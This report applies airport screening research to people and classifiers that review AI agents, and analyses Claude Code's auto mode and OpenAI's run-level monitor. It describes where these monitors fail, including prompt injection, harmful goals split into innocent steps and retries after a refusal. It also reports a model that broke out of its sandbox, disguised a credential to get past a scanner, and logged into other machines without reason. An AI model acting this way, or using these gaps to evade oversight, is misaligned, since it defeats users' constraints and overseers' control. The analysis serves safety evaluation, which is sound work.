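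The European Union limits continuous baggage screening to 20 minutes, after which screeners take a break or rotate to another task. Buser suspects that the limit comes from classic vigilance experiments, in which people watched for occasional signals and often got worse at it after 15 to 20 minutes. Those signals were usually brief, so people could miss one if their attention lapsed for a moment. But a baggage image, like an agent's transcript, stays in view until the screener makes a decision.

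In Buser's laboratory test, half of the screeners worked for an hour without a break and the others took a ten-minute break after every 20 minutes of work. Neither group became worse at telling bags with threats from bags without them, and breaks made no difference to how well screeners did this. But screeners without breaks reported more distress, which could affect their work over months.

Buser then studied 22 airport screeners who were allowed to work for up to an hour at a time. Over four months, their detection of fake threats fell during a session only when they had to inspect many images per minute. An earlier study of another airport had found a similar pattern, with detection falling by two percentage points in sessions of up to 30 minutes when workload was high. Buser's screeners also made faster decisions and sent fewer bags for a manual search as time passed, which suggests that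 they became less willing to judge that a bag contained a threat.

The screeners could stop whenever they felt tired, and on average they stopped after 35 minutes. The longest sessions therefore came from people who still felt able to continue, so compulsory hour-long sessions might produce worse results. Buser suggests that airports consider a limit of 30 to 40 minutes.

These findings suggest that a developer should worry about the pace of review before its length. Hiring more reviewers slows the pace, but still only one in every 1,100 runs they review is dangerous. Halving the classifier's false alarms reduces the workload just as much and also nearly doubles the share of reviewed runs that are dangerous.

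### Fake weapons in real bags

Many airports test screeners with threat image projection, software that adds a stored picture of a fake weapon or bomb to the X-ray images of 1–4% of passengers' bags. A screener who reports the threat learns immediately that it was fake, and the system records every hit and miss. Airports typically calculate each screener's hit rate every six months, and some send screeners with low rates for more training.

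The score is noisy if a screener has seen few fakes. Buser analysed 1.2 million of them, shown to 728 screeners over four years, and measured reliability as the correlation between screeners' hit rates on two comparable sets. About 100 fakes per screener gave a reliability of 0.7, enough for a first indication of who needs help. If a test with reliability $r$ becomes $n$ times as long, its reliability rises to

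$$\frac{nr}{1+(n-1)r}.$$

Buser found that this standard formula, the Spearman–Brown prediction, fitted the airport's data well. According to the formula, it takes about 170 fakes for a score to reach a reliability of 0.8, the minimum recommended when the score has consequences for the screener.

Reliability also fell over time. Reaching a reliability of 0.7 took 92 fakes in the first six months and 205 in the last six. The average hit rate had risen, which left smaller differences between screeners. Some of that improvement may have come from learning to recognize the pictures, so Buser recommends replacing about a tenth of them every year.

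Buser checked whether the score reflects real ability by comparing it with the results of 1,194 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through the checkpoint. Screeners who caught more fakes were also more likely to catch the real items. But screeners' overall hit rate was lower in the covert tests (79.5%) than on the fakes. Some fakes may be easy to recognise as fakes. Buser cites a study in which about a third of the projected images looked unrealistic. Threat image projection can help identify weaker screeners, but it probably underestimates how many real weapons they miss.

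A hit rate also doesn't measure false alarms. A screener could catch every fake by sending every bag for a manual search, so an airport must also measure the share of harmless bags each screener rejects.

### Can fakes improve detection?

*Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) lists several failed attempts to reduce the effect, including making searchers wait before answering and showing them which parts of an image they had not looked at. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven attempts by Wolfe and colleagues. The only one that worked was inserting bursts of images in which targets were common, with feedback after each answer, but this also increased false alarms.

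Becker and colleagues spread the extra targets out, as threat image projection does. Students looked for a letter T among Ls in 250 images, a tenth of which contained a T. Adding 50 images with a T, each followed by feedback, improved detection in the original 250 without increasing false alarms. In a harder version with two possible targets, T and O, detection rose from 68% to 76%.

The improvement depended on which targets the researchers added. When all the extra images contained a T, students became better at finding Ts but no better at finding Os. Eye tracking in the harder version showed that students looked first at shapes resembling the target they had seen most often in the extra images. They did not search more of each image. So a developer who seeds only examples of an agent deleting files should not expect reviewers to become better at noticing data theft.

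Chen and Howe had less success with a task closer to mammography. Students looked for blurred discs representing tumours among similar harmless ones. In one arrangement, two people read each image and a third settled disagreements. In the other, a single person made the first reading, and extra images with known targets raised the apparent prevalence from 4% to 44%. The second arrangement probably found more targets, but false alarms almost tripled and people were no better at telling targets from harmless discs. The added targets mainly made people more willing to report a target. That may be worthwhile if a miss is much worse than a false alarm, but Chen and Howe thought it produced too many false alarms for breast screening.

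It is unclear whether airports get this benefit. Becker and colleagues' extra images raised the share with a target from 10% to 25%, whereas airports add fake threats to at most a few bags in a hundred. Fleck and Mitroff's searchers still missed 31% of targets when only 2% of searches contained one. A small number of fakes can be enough to measure how often screeners catch threats but too few to help them catch more.

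### Applying this to people who review agents

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a framework written for the Australian government, recommends several protections for people who oversee AI agents. The experiments above provide some support for these protections, but those experiments all used images. The next section describes a test of people who approve agents' commands.

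One proposal is to cap each reviewer's workload, with separate limits for different levels of risk. The organisation would track how long cases wait, how long reviewers spend on each one and how often they overrule the agent. When the workload exceeded the limit, the organisation would slow the agents down, pause less important agents or add reviewers. The airport studies support limiting the pace of work, but a limit of about five images a minute does not convert into a number of transcripts. A developer would have to set its own limit by measuring how detection changes as the workload increases.

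Developers could rotate reviewers regularly, as airports do with screeners. The evidence that rotation improves detection is weak, but it may reduce distress, and it wastes little time if reviewers have other useful work to do.

Reid and colleagues also propose seeding the queue of actions awaiting approval with errors. These could be synthetic failures, known bad outputs, or replays of past near misses. For past cases, experts would first establish the right answer with plenty of time, and the organisation would then measure how often reviewers reach it under their normal workload. The difference would show how many recognisable failures reviewers miss because of their working conditions.

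Measuring individual reviewers this way is slow. Suppose a reviewer reads 50 runs a day and 3% of them are seeded. The reviewer would need 67 working days to collect the 100 results that gave a reliability of 0.7 at the airport. A team of ten would collect 100 results in about seven days, enough to estimate its overall detection rate to within roughly eight percentage points. It therefore makes sense to measure the team first and judge individuals only after several months.

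Improving detection with seeded runs would take many more of them. If reviewers read 1,000 flagged runs a week, raising the share of dangerous ones to 10% would require about 110 seeded runs, and raising it to 50% would double the workload. A short burst of seeded runs at the start of a shift would add less work. Chen and Howe warn that the effect of a burst can wear off within a few dozen images, although it lasted into the next set in the test of airport officers.

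The seeded runs would have to look real. If they all came from the same generator, reviewers could learn its patterns, as the detectors trained on synthetic hijacked runs did. Replaying real incidents avoids this problem, but they are scarce and reviewers may remember them. The system should reveal that a run was seeded as soon as the reviewer gives a verdict, so that nobody responds to an incident that did not happen. Evans and colleagues did this in the clinic, telling radiologists about a test case only if they tried to file an abnormal report on it.

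A developer can also let reviewers take back an answer, as Fleck and Mitroff did. This is easy when people read finished runs. When they approve actions in advance, the system would have to hold each approved action for a few seconds, because withdrawing approval doesn't help after the agent has, for example, deleted a database.

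## The classifier that approves actions in Claude Code

Claude Code originally asked users for permission before most actions that could change anything. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* reports that within weeks, users were paying less attention to each request, a problem known as approval fatigue. Auto mode replaces most of these requests with a classifier. Anthropic published its design in March 2026 and a comparison with human approval in August, so error rates are available for both the classifier and the people it replaces.

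### How auto mode decides

In the design that Anthropic set out in March, each action the agent proposes goes through up to five steps.

1. Permission rules come first. Tools that can't change anything, such as file search, run at once, and so do commands that the user has specifically allowed. Auto mode suspends rules broad enough to let any program run, because they would let the most dangerous commands skip the classifier.
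2. The agent can edit files inside the project folder without review. Version control keeps the earlier versions, so the user can inspect the edits and undo them.
3. Everything else, including shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system) and web requests, goes to a language model. Its instructions tell it to "err on the side of blocking", and it answers only yes or no.
4. If this first stage blocks the action, the model reads the same input again and reasons in writing before it decides. The action runs if the second stage clears it.
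5. If the second stage also blocks the action, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to find a safer way instead of working around the block. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, auto mode hands the decision back to the user.

The classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's actions. It doesn't see the agent's explanations, which could bias it toward approval, or the results of the actions, which could include hostile instructions from a file or web page. Anthropic also tested a classifier that read everything, but it did worse on overeager actions. A version that read only the actions missed the fewest dangerous actions, but it blocked things the user had plainly asked for.

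The classifier follows written rules about what to block. According to Anthropic's configuration guide, the user's approval can't lift a "hard" block, such as the block on sending confidential data outside the organisation. It can lift a "soft" block, but only if the user's message describes the exact action. For example, "force-push this branch" authorises a force-push, which overwrites the shared history of a project's code, but "clean up the repo" does not.

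Auto mode became the default in most Claude apps on three plans at the end of October, and by late November Anthropic's documentation listed it as the default for interactive coding sessions on every plan. The classifier now normally runs on Claude Sonnet 5 instead of Sonnet 4.6. In March the default rules blocked the agent from sending code straight to a project's main branch, but they now allow it unless the content breaks another rule.

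### Why a cheap retry allows more blocking

Suppose a missed dangerous action costs 1,000 dollars on average. If each false alarm interrupts a user at a cost of 5 dollars, the cost rule given earlier sets the threshold for blocking at a 0.5% probability of danger. If a false alarm instead makes the agent try another way, at a cost of 5 cents, the threshold falls to 0.005%, so the system can block on much weaker suspicion.

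Retries also keep long sessions going. Auto mode's false-alarm rate in Anthropic's tests was 0.4%. If errors are independent, a system that stopped at the first block would cut short 55% of harmless sessions with 200 reviewed actions. With retries, a session would reach the limit of 20 blocks from false alarms alone after about 5,000 reviewed actions.

Few blocks reach the user. Cursor, which makes a rival coding tool with a similar design, reports that its classifier blocks about 4% of the actions it reviews, but that only about 7% of chats are interrupted.

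But a retry also gives a dangerous action another chance. If a classifier misses 17% of dangerous attempts and each attempt is independent, at least one of three attempts gets through 43% of the time. The limit on blocks is meant to stop an agent that keeps trying. In March, auto mode ended unattended runs that reached the limit, because there was no user to hand the decision to. It now refuses the action and lets the run continue, which weakens the safeguard for unattended runs.

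### Error rates by stage

Anthropic measured false alarms on 10,000 ordinary tool calls by its employees. It measured misses on the 52 real overeager actions described earlier and on 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data.

| | Harmless actions blocked | Real dangerous actions missed | Synthetic data leaks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage only | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

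The second stage releases about 95% of the harmless actions and about 11% of the dangerous actions that the first stage blocks. If 1,000 of a million reviewed actions were dangerous, it would remove about 81,000 false alarms and let through another 104 dangerous actions, or about 780 fewer false alarms for each extra miss.

A retry costs as little as 5 cents only while false alarms are rare, so the low total of 39 dollars for 780 false alarms is not a good reason to drop the second stage. With a false-alarm rate of 8.5%, an agent would reach the limit of 20 blocks after about 235 harmless actions. It would also often have no other way to proceed, because the blocked action was the one the user wanted.

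Bayes' rule gives the precision of the blocks at different prevalences.

| Share of reviewed actions that are dangerous | Precision, first stage only | Precision, both stages |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 10% | 68% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.1% | 17% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.1% | 2.0% |

Even with both stages, five out of six blocks are false at a prevalence of 1 in 1,000, and 49 out of 50 are false at 1 in 10,000. A precision of 2% would burden a team that had to investigate every block, but it matters much less here because the agent handles most blocks itself.

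### Nine misses in 52 cases

A miss rate of 17% on 52 actions is about nine misses. The Wilson interval, a standard way to calculate the uncertainty in a proportion, shows how little so few cases can establish. If the measured rate is $\hat m$ and the number of cases is $n$, the 95% interval is

$$\frac{\hat m+\dfrac{z^2}{2n}\pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat m(1-\hat m)}{n}+\dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\dfrac{z^2}{n}}, \qquad z=1.96.$$

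With nine misses in 52 cases, the interval for the miss rate runs from about 9% to 30%. In the example with 1,000 dangerous actions, auto mode might therefore let through about 90 to 300. Precision would stay between 15% and 19%. Narrowing the interval to five percentage points on either side would take about 220 real dangerous actions, roughly four times as many as Anthropic had.

The interval accounts only for chance, not for dangerous actions that are missing from the test set because nobody noticed them. Anthropic also used this set to tune the first stage, so that stage's miss rate on new cases is probably higher than 6.6%. Past incidents are another source of real cases, and a later section describes a replay of auto mode on some of them.

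In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but accepted weak evidence that the user had agreed to the action. For example, it treated a user's request to clean up a proposed code change as permission for a force-push. Anthropic tried to fix the problem by rewording the classifier's instructions, but the drawbacks of every fix it found outweighed the benefits.

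A classifier that checks for consent can also fail when somebody deceives the user, just as a bank's checks can fail when a customer believes in a fake investment. In an internal exercise in February 2026, before the launch of auto mode, Anthropic tricked an employee into giving Claude a request with a harmful step hidden among ordinary ones. Claude carried out the harmful step in 24 of 25 attempts. The company concluded that only limits on what the agent can reach would reliably prevent this, because a request typed by the user looks authorised. Auto mode later gained a hard block on leaking data, which helps when the hidden step is a leak because the block applies whether or not the user consented.

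### How often people catch a dangerous command

Anthropic reported in August that users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts, compared with 93% in March. Nearly all the prompts are for safe commands, so the high approval rate does not by itself show carelessness. But users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents before it starts work, so they do object when they read what they are asked to approve. Many have stopped reading the prompts, and a quarter of interactive sessions start with permission checks switched off.

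To find out whether people notice dangerous commands, Anthropic recruited 1,053 paid professional testers through a research vendor. The testers did coding tasks in an environment built for the study. They knew they were being evaluated, but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. None of the dangerous commands ran. Anthropic also tested auto mode on the same commands.

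| | Auto mode blocked it | Auto mode allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 | 143 (13.6%) |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 (86.4%) |
| Total | 937 (89.0%) | 116 (11.0%) | 1,053 |

The testers would have added almost nothing as a second check on auto mode, because they approved so many commands that they caught only six of its 116 misses. Requiring approval from both would have raised sensitivity from 89.0% to 89.6%. The gain was this small even though the testers' misses were nearly independent of auto mode's, with a correlation of about 0.09, which usually makes a second reader useful.

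A refusal was also weak evidence of danger. If the testers refused harmless prompts about 3% of the time, as ordinary users do, a refusal multiplied the odds of danger by about 4.5. At the error rates from March, a block by auto mode multiplies those odds by about 200.

Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed the same. Habit, fatigue and the low-prevalence effect could each explain the decline. Some of it may also reflect differences between people, since testers who click quickly get through more prompts. Fatigue cannot be the whole problem, because even early in a session testers missed about five out of six dangerous commands.

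Anthropic was testing its own product and had a commercial interest in the result. The testers were not working on their own code, so they had little to lose from a bad command. A developer with a live customer database might read more carefully. The commands were also clearly dangerous, which probably made them easier for auto mode than the 52 real cases, where the difficulty was judging consent. Anthropic does not report how often the testers or auto mode blocked harmless commands, or how many different commands it used. If it used only a few, the 1,053 results are weaker evidence about new commands than results from 1,053 different commands would be.

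These objections are unlikely to reverse the result for people who approve prompts out of habit, because auto mode caught more than six times as many commands. They matter more for people who review carefully, and Anthropic still recommends that people personally review important changes to live systems. The software developer Simon Willison agreed that frequent approval prompts do not produce safe behaviour, but pointed to the 11% that auto mode missed and asked for more independent evidence.

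### Attacks and real sessions

Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, spent two weeks inserting synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. It shared some of the successful attacks with Anthropic, which strengthened the classifier mainly by giving it more context, such as whether a code repository is public. Apollo then tested the new version on attacks that Anthropic had never seen. The new version caught about half of the attacks the old one had missed, and missed about 2% of those the old one had caught. Across the shared and unseen attacks, the classifier's miss rate fell from 12% to 7%.

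The test on unseen attacks is good evidence that the improvement extended beyond Apollo's examples. However, Anthropic does not report the false-alarm rate before and after the change. A classifier that blocked more of everything would also have missed fewer attacks, so the result does not show how much of the improvement came from better distinguishing attacks from safe actions.

In another evaluation that Anthropic commissioned, Trajectory Labs made 720 attempts to hijack Claude through planted instructions, and none succeeded in auto mode. But the newest Claude models resisted almost all of these attacks even without auto mode. Their average failure rate was 0.09%, or less than one success in 720 attempts, so this test provides little evidence about the classifier.

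Anthropic also compared manual approval with auto mode in real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. A model graded how severe any harm was and whether the user had explicitly asked for the action. Serious harm that the user had not asked for appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have differed in experience or tasks. The percentages also cover only flagged sessions. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the safety systems flag 1,000 of every million manual sessions and 3,000 of every million auto mode sessions, perhaps because auto mode sessions run longer. The published percentages would then mean 63 seriously harmful sessions per million with manual approval and 72 with auto mode. A fair comparison would assign the mode at random and count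 harm in all sessions, flagged or not.

### A stress test with 81% misses

Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, found a far higher miss rate in the first independent test of auto mode. They wrote 128 requests for routine maintenance, such as deleting old branches of code or cancelling jobs. Each request made the user's aim clear but left open which targets the agent could touch, how far the effects could spread or how risky the action was. The agent took 253 actions that changed something. Auto mode let through 81% of those that went beyond what the user had authorised (95% confidence interval 74% to 87%).

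BestHub's summary of the study, *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*, gives the overall counts. Combining them with the published rates produces this breakdown.

| | Unauthorised actions | Of these, blocked | Authorised actions | Of these, blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by the classifier | 91 | 27 | 69 | 22 |
| File edits inside the project | 51 | 0 | 42 | 0 |
| All | 142 | 27 | 111 | 22 |

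The classifier blocked 30% of the unauthorised actions it reviewed and 32% of the authorised ones, so on these tasks a block was no evidence that an action was unauthorised. A different threshold would probably not have helped. One likely reason the classifier could not distinguish the two is that authorisation often depended on facts such as who owned a job. The agent can look these up, but the classifier does not read the results.

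Both this miss rate and Anthropic's 17% can be right, because they describe different sets of actions. Anthropic measured the classifier on actions that somebody had recognised as dangerous. Ji and colleagues used only ambiguous requests and counted everything the agent did, including edits that the classifier never reviews. If a share $u$ of dangerous actions skips the classifier, and the classifier misses a share $m$ of the rest, the overall miss rate is

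$$u+(1-u)\,m.$$

In the stress test, $u$ was 36% and $m$ was 70%, which gives an overall miss rate of 81%. If the classifier had missed only 17% of the actions it reviewed, the overall rate would still have been 47%. The unreviewed edits therefore explain a large part of the difference, and the ambiguity of the requests explains much of the rest.

Neither study measured what share of dangerous actions comes from tasks like these, and the miss rate in ordinary use depends on that share. If a tenth do and the others resemble Anthropic's 52, the overall miss rate is about 23%, and if half do, it is 49%.

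Counting every unauthorised edit as a miss may be too harsh, because version control can undo many of them. But an edit can sometimes have the same effect as a command the classifier would have reviewed. Ji and colleagues saw this most often in tasks of clearing out old files, where the miss rate was 93%. Auto mode now reviews edits to certain protected files even inside the project. The study also dates from April, when the classifier ran on an older model, so its figures may not hold for the current version.

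### Harm that the command does not reveal

Two more recent independent tests help show where auto mode is weak. In *Ajar*, Sharma, Lin and colleagues (2026) gave it both tool calls that a task did not need and legitimate ones. They weighted each unneeded call by its potential harm, from 1 for a lookup to 27 for an irreversible action involving money or another person. Auto mode allowed 30% of the unneeded calls by weight, while four research systems allowed 8% to 13%. It refused at most 2.5% of the legitimate calls, compared with 5% to 40% for the others.

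Auto mode is therefore permissive by comparison, as expected from its low false-alarm rate. However, the 30% is not a miss rate, because some unneeded calls are not dangerous and auto mode is not meant to block all of them.

*Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested cases where the command looks harmless but starts a program that damages files. Each of the 102 dangerous tasks was paired with a safe task that had the same request and command but a harmless program. A classifier that reads only the request and the command gets the same input for both, so it cannot tell them apart at any threshold. Willison had raised a similar worry in August about software packages that do more than they appear to.

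With auto mode, 63% of the dangerous tasks ended in harm, compared with 72% when nothing checked the agent's commands. On another set of 682 tasks, where the harm was often easier to see, the figures were 14.8% and 19.7%. The runs without checks used different software around the agent, which may account for some of the difference. The researchers also ran auto mode's classifier on an OpenAI model, so the results are better evidence about its design than about the product Anthropic ships.

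Their system, Caper, runs each command in a sealed copy of the agent's environment before approving it. Caper records which files the command changed, which protected files it read and which network connections it attempted. A language model then compares these effects with the user's request. If the model rejects the command, Caper restores the earlier state and gives the agent the reason. When Wu and colleagues replaced auto mode's classifier with Caper inside Claude Code, harm on the 102 tasks fell from 63% to 7%, and false blocks on the safe twins fell from 3.9% to 2.0%.

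Caper improved both error rates because it gave the classifier new information, whereas moving a threshold improves one at the expense of the other. But restoring the environment can't recall data that has already left it, so Caper has to block network access during the trial run. A program may also behave differently the next time it runs. Wu and colleagues did not test attackers who had adapted to the system.

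## OpenAI's monitor for a long-running model

Auto mode judges actions one at a time. In 2026 OpenAI added a monitor that judges the whole run, because a new model had found ways around controls that checked single actions. The model could work alone for very long periods and had already disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a well-known claim in geometry. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes what happened during limited internal use.

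Earlier models usually gave up when they met a restriction, but this one often kept trying. In one test, its task was to speed up the training of a small language model and post the results only to Slack, a workplace messaging app. The model instead followed the public benchmark's instructions to post results on GitHub, a site where developers share code. It spent an hour finding a weakness in the sandbox meant to block its outside access, then uploaded its method. OpenAI soon closed the submission, but other participants had already copied the method.

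In another task, the model tried to obtain other systems' private solutions from the server that graded the work. A scanner blocked the first attempt because it detected a login credential. The model then disguised the credential and wrote, in both its reasoning and its comments to the user, that it was doing so to get past the scanner.

OpenAI's evaluations had not captured these failures, so the company paused access to the model. It turned the failures into new tests and trained the model to remember its instructions better over long runs. It also built a monitor that watches each run for signs that the model is bypassing a user's constraint or a safety boundary. The monitor can pause the run and alert the user, who reviews the agent's actions and decides whether it may continue.

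### Replaying the failures

OpenAI tested the monitor by rerunning a "small set" of the environments where the model had misbehaved, this time with the new safeguards. The safeguards caught considerably more misaligned actions than before, and OpenAI judged all the misses to be low in severity. It then restored limited access and reported in July, several weeks later, that it had seen no serious circumvention since.

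Real failures make a better test than synthetic ones, but OpenAI had designed the safeguards in response to these failures. The replay is therefore better evidence that the safeguards fixed known problems than that they would catch new ones. The model also did not always repeat its earlier behaviour, so some replays may not have tested the monitor.

OpenAI did not publish the number of environments, the share of actions caught or the false-alarm rate. The number of environments matters because catching every severe action proves little if there were only a few. If the replay had included 20 severe actions, a monitor that misses 14% of them on average would still have had about a 5% chance of catching them all.

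The missing false-alarm rate is a bigger gap, because a monitor that paused every run would have passed the replay perfectly. OpenAI describes the first version as deliberately conservative and has since tuned it to reduce unnecessary interruptions. Users were evidently getting false alarms, but outsiders cannot tell how many.

Some of the misses may also deserve a higher grade. In one, the model's commands kept hanging, so it tried to kill every process it had permission to kill on that machine. The command timed out and did nothing. In another, the model logged in without a good reason to other machines belonging to its user, and tried but failed to get into some belonging to other employees. These actions did little or no damage, but the same monitor might also miss a later attempt that succeeds.

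### One action or the whole run

OpenAI argues for judging whole runs because each step can look acceptable while the sequence leads to something the user would never have approved. For example, a model may retry a command that has been refused. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, has an action-level check called Auto-review, in which a second model can refuse risky commands. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test that starts just after such a refusal. An older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, tried to get round the refusal in 5% of runs, mostly by retrying a similar command. A monitor that reads only the current command may let the retry through because the refusal appears earlier in the run.

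Judging each action separately also creates many chances for a false alarm. The table extends the earlier auto mode calculation, which assumes independent errors, to shorter and longer runs.

| Actions in a run | Harmless runs flagged at 0.4% per action | Rate per action that would flag only 1% of harmless runs |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 8% | 1 in 2,000 |
| 200 | 55% | 1 in 20,000 |
| 2,000 | 99.97% | 1 in 200,000 |

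This rate of false alarms is tolerable in auto mode because most of them lead only to a retry. If each flag paused the run until a person responded, a harmless run of 2,000 actions would stop eight times on average.

The choice of unit also changes prevalence. Suppose each run has 200 actions, one run in 1,000 is harmful, and four actions in each harmful run contribute to the harm. Prevalence is then 1 in 1,000 for runs but 1 in 50,000 for actions. With 90% sensitivity and a 0.4% false-alarm rate, precision would be 18% for a monitor that scores runs and 0.4% for one that scores actions. Using the same false-alarm rate for both favors the run-level monitor, because that rate is much harder to achieve on a run of 200 actions than on one action. As with grouped network alerts, the larger unit helps only if the monitor combines evidence better. A developer can report both figures, as fraud teams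 do when they count cards as well as payments.

To prevent harm, a run-level monitor has to check the run repeatedly while it is running. Each check is another chance for a false alarm, but consecutive checks cover mostly the same text, so their errors are strongly correlated.

Repeated reading also takes a lot of compute. If the monitor starts from the beginning each time, the amount of text it reads grows roughly with the square of the run's length, as Pramod and colleagues point out. Suppose each of 200 steps adds 500 tokens (words or parts of words). Reading every step once takes 100,000 tokens, but re-reading the whole run after every step takes about 10 million. Checking only after every 20th step reduces this to 550,000, but up to 20 actions can happen before the monitor reads them. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledges that monitoring its newest model has a "significant compute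 cost".

### Flags that come in time

The benchmark by Pramod and colleagues consists of about 6,200 synthetic transcripts. In some, a user splits a harmful goal into three to thirteen innocent-looking requests. In others, an instruction planted in a tool's output hijacks the agent. The rest are harmless counterparts, including runs in which the agent refuses.

The first flag counts as timely only if it falls inside the harm window, which runs from the first harmful commitment to the completion of the harm. In one transcript, the window opens at message 25, when the agent commits to sending a fake security email, and closes at message 68, when it mails the stolen passwords to the attacker. The typical window is ten messages long for split requests but only two for planted instructions.

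Pramod and colleagues tested 17 monitor set-ups and allowed a false-alarm rate of up to 10%. The table gives results for four that used Google's Gemma 4 model. "Flagged" is ordinary sensitivity, which counts a flag anywhere in the run.

| What the monitor reads and judges | Split requests: AUROC | Flagged | Flagged in time | Planted instructions: AUROC | Flagged | Flagged in time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
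| Current message; the agent's action | 0.90 | 78% | 33% | 0.92 | 82% | 62% |
| Whole conversation; overall intent | 0.96 | 96% | 17% | 0.52 | – | – |
| Whole conversation; the agent's current action | 0.95 | 94% | 43% | 0.99 | 99.7% | 95% |
| Quotes that a first model extracts from the conversation | 0.95 | 93% | 50% | 0.99 | 99.5% | 90% |

The dashes mark the monitor described earlier that had no usable threshold on planted instructions.

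The first and third monitors judge the same thing, but the third also reads what came before. This context improved sensitivity and timing on both kinds of attack. The second monitor had the same context but judged the overall intent of the tasks. On split requests it had the highest AUROC of the four but the worst timing, and on planted instructions it did barely better than chance. These results favour a monitor that reads the whole run but judges what the agent is doing now.

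The timing measure is strict. The second monitor often flagged the user's request one message before the agent acted on it, which many developers would be happy with. Adjusted for this, its timing was about as good as the third monitor's. Allowing flags up to four messages early raised the timely share by 14 to 27 percentage points for the five monitors compared, without changing their ranking.

Pramod and colleagues report sensitivity at a fixed false-alarm rate instead of F1, which depends on how common harmful runs are in the benchmark. A monitor with 94% sensitivity and a 10% false-alarm rate has an F1 of 92% if half of the runs are harmful, but 1.8% if one in 1,000 is. A developer can also set the threshold for a fixed false-alarm rate using only harmless runs. But a 10% cap would be too high for the invented company, whose million runs a week could produce up to 100,000 false alarms.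 Sensitivity would be lower under a cap its reviewers could handle.

Even at this cap, with most of the models tested, monitors that judged the agent's actions flagged between 28% and 48% of runs in which the agent refused to take the first harmful action. The monitor that judged overall intent usually gave the refusal a score of 8 or 9 out of 10. Monitors like these would interrupt many runs in which the agent had already made the right decision.

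The timing results are probably optimistic. The researchers chose the thresholds on the same harmless runs they used for evaluation, and setting them in advance lowered the share of split-request runs flagged in time by about 12 percentage points on average. A single model wrote all the agents' messages and tool outputs. Language models also decided where the harm began in the split-request runs, and in a check on 40 of these runs, two models chose the same message in only 27.

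### Longer runs look more suspicious

A monitor that reads the whole run may also become less accurate as the run gets longer. Yang, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *Paranoid Monitors*, tested this with an agent that reads a user's emails to find out how much she owes her friends and then pays them. They lengthened the transcripts, some to more than 50,000 tokens, by adding irrelevant email and file searches. In a malicious run, the agent might pay an address with one letter changed or split a large forbidden transfer into several small ones. Each malicious run had a matching harmless run without the violation.

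The monitors rated suspicion from 1 to 5. On short transcripts, malicious runs scored clearly higher on average than harmless ones. With Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the monitor, the difference fell to about zero on transcripts longer than 50,000 tokens, and some harmless runs above 30,000 tokens scored higher than malicious ones. Yang and colleagues think monitors rate runs as suspicious by default when they miss the details.

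As a remedy, the researchers split the work between two models. The first extracts the relevant facts, such as who was paid and what the user had allowed, and the second judges only this list. The average difference in scores rose above 1.5 for most kinds of violation, even in the longest runs. However, the researchers wrote separate extraction instructions for each kind of violation, while the ordinary monitor received one general instruction. Part of the improvement may therefore come from telling the first model what to look for, which a developer could not do for an unforeseen danger. The second model also sometimes missed the significance of split payments because the list described them neutrally.

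The study used models from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may handle long transcripts better. But agents now work for days, and their transcripts can be far longer than 50,000 tokens. A threshold set on short runs could flag far too many long ones, so a developer should measure the false-alarm rate separately for each. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) warns users that its safeguards may pause legitimate work, including long-running agent tasks.

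Longer runs may also contain more real violations. OpenAI tested agents on chains of related tasks in which what they were allowed to do often changed without the user saying so. It found moderate violations, such as carrying information between unrelated tasks, in 8.6% of chains with seven tasks and 19.7% of chains with twelve. If every task carried the same risk, the rate for twelve tasks would be about 14%. The agents may have become more likely to commit violations as the chains grew, or the grader may have become more likely to flag the same behavior. Chance could also explain some of the difference.

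### Monitoring customers' agents

In September 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra with a version, for customers' agents, of its internal monitor. The monitor reads the agent's reasoning and actions and looks for signs that the agent is exceeding its instructions, for example by transferring sensitive data or deleting things the user wanted to keep. It works alongside the agent and does not approve actions in advance. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring*, a guide for developers, warns that an action may be complete before the monitor identifies a problem, and that stopping the conversation does not undo the action.

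The monitor's capabilities depend on how the customer uses the model. An API is an interface that lets a developer's own software send requests to the model.

| Where the agent runs | What happens after a serious flag |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT and Codex | The conversation pauses or ends, and the user can sometimes review and resume it |
| Responses API, if requests preserve the conversation's context in certain ways | The conversation stops and cannot resume |
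| Responses API, otherwise | The developer can receive an alert, but the conversation continues |
| Chat Completions API | This monitor does not cover it |

In the third case, the requests share no lasting identifier, so the monitor cannot join them into one run. It loses much of the advantage of run-level scoring, and harm spread over many requests is harder to detect.

False alarms also do more harm in some of these settings than in others. A Codex user who sees that the agent did nothing wrong can often let it continue. According to OpenAI's *Why was my chat paused or ended as a precaution?*, users on mobile devices and customers whose data OpenAI does not retain may get no detailed explanation and cannot resume, so a false alarm can end their task.

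OpenAI tells developers not to retry a task automatically after a stop, and to have somebody check what the agent has already changed, because the monitor may have flagged something that has already happened. Auto mode blocks an action before it does any harm, so it can let its agent try another way immediately. An alert from OpenAI that reports a pause confirms only that OpenAI registered a block, so the developer still has to check whether the agent stopped.

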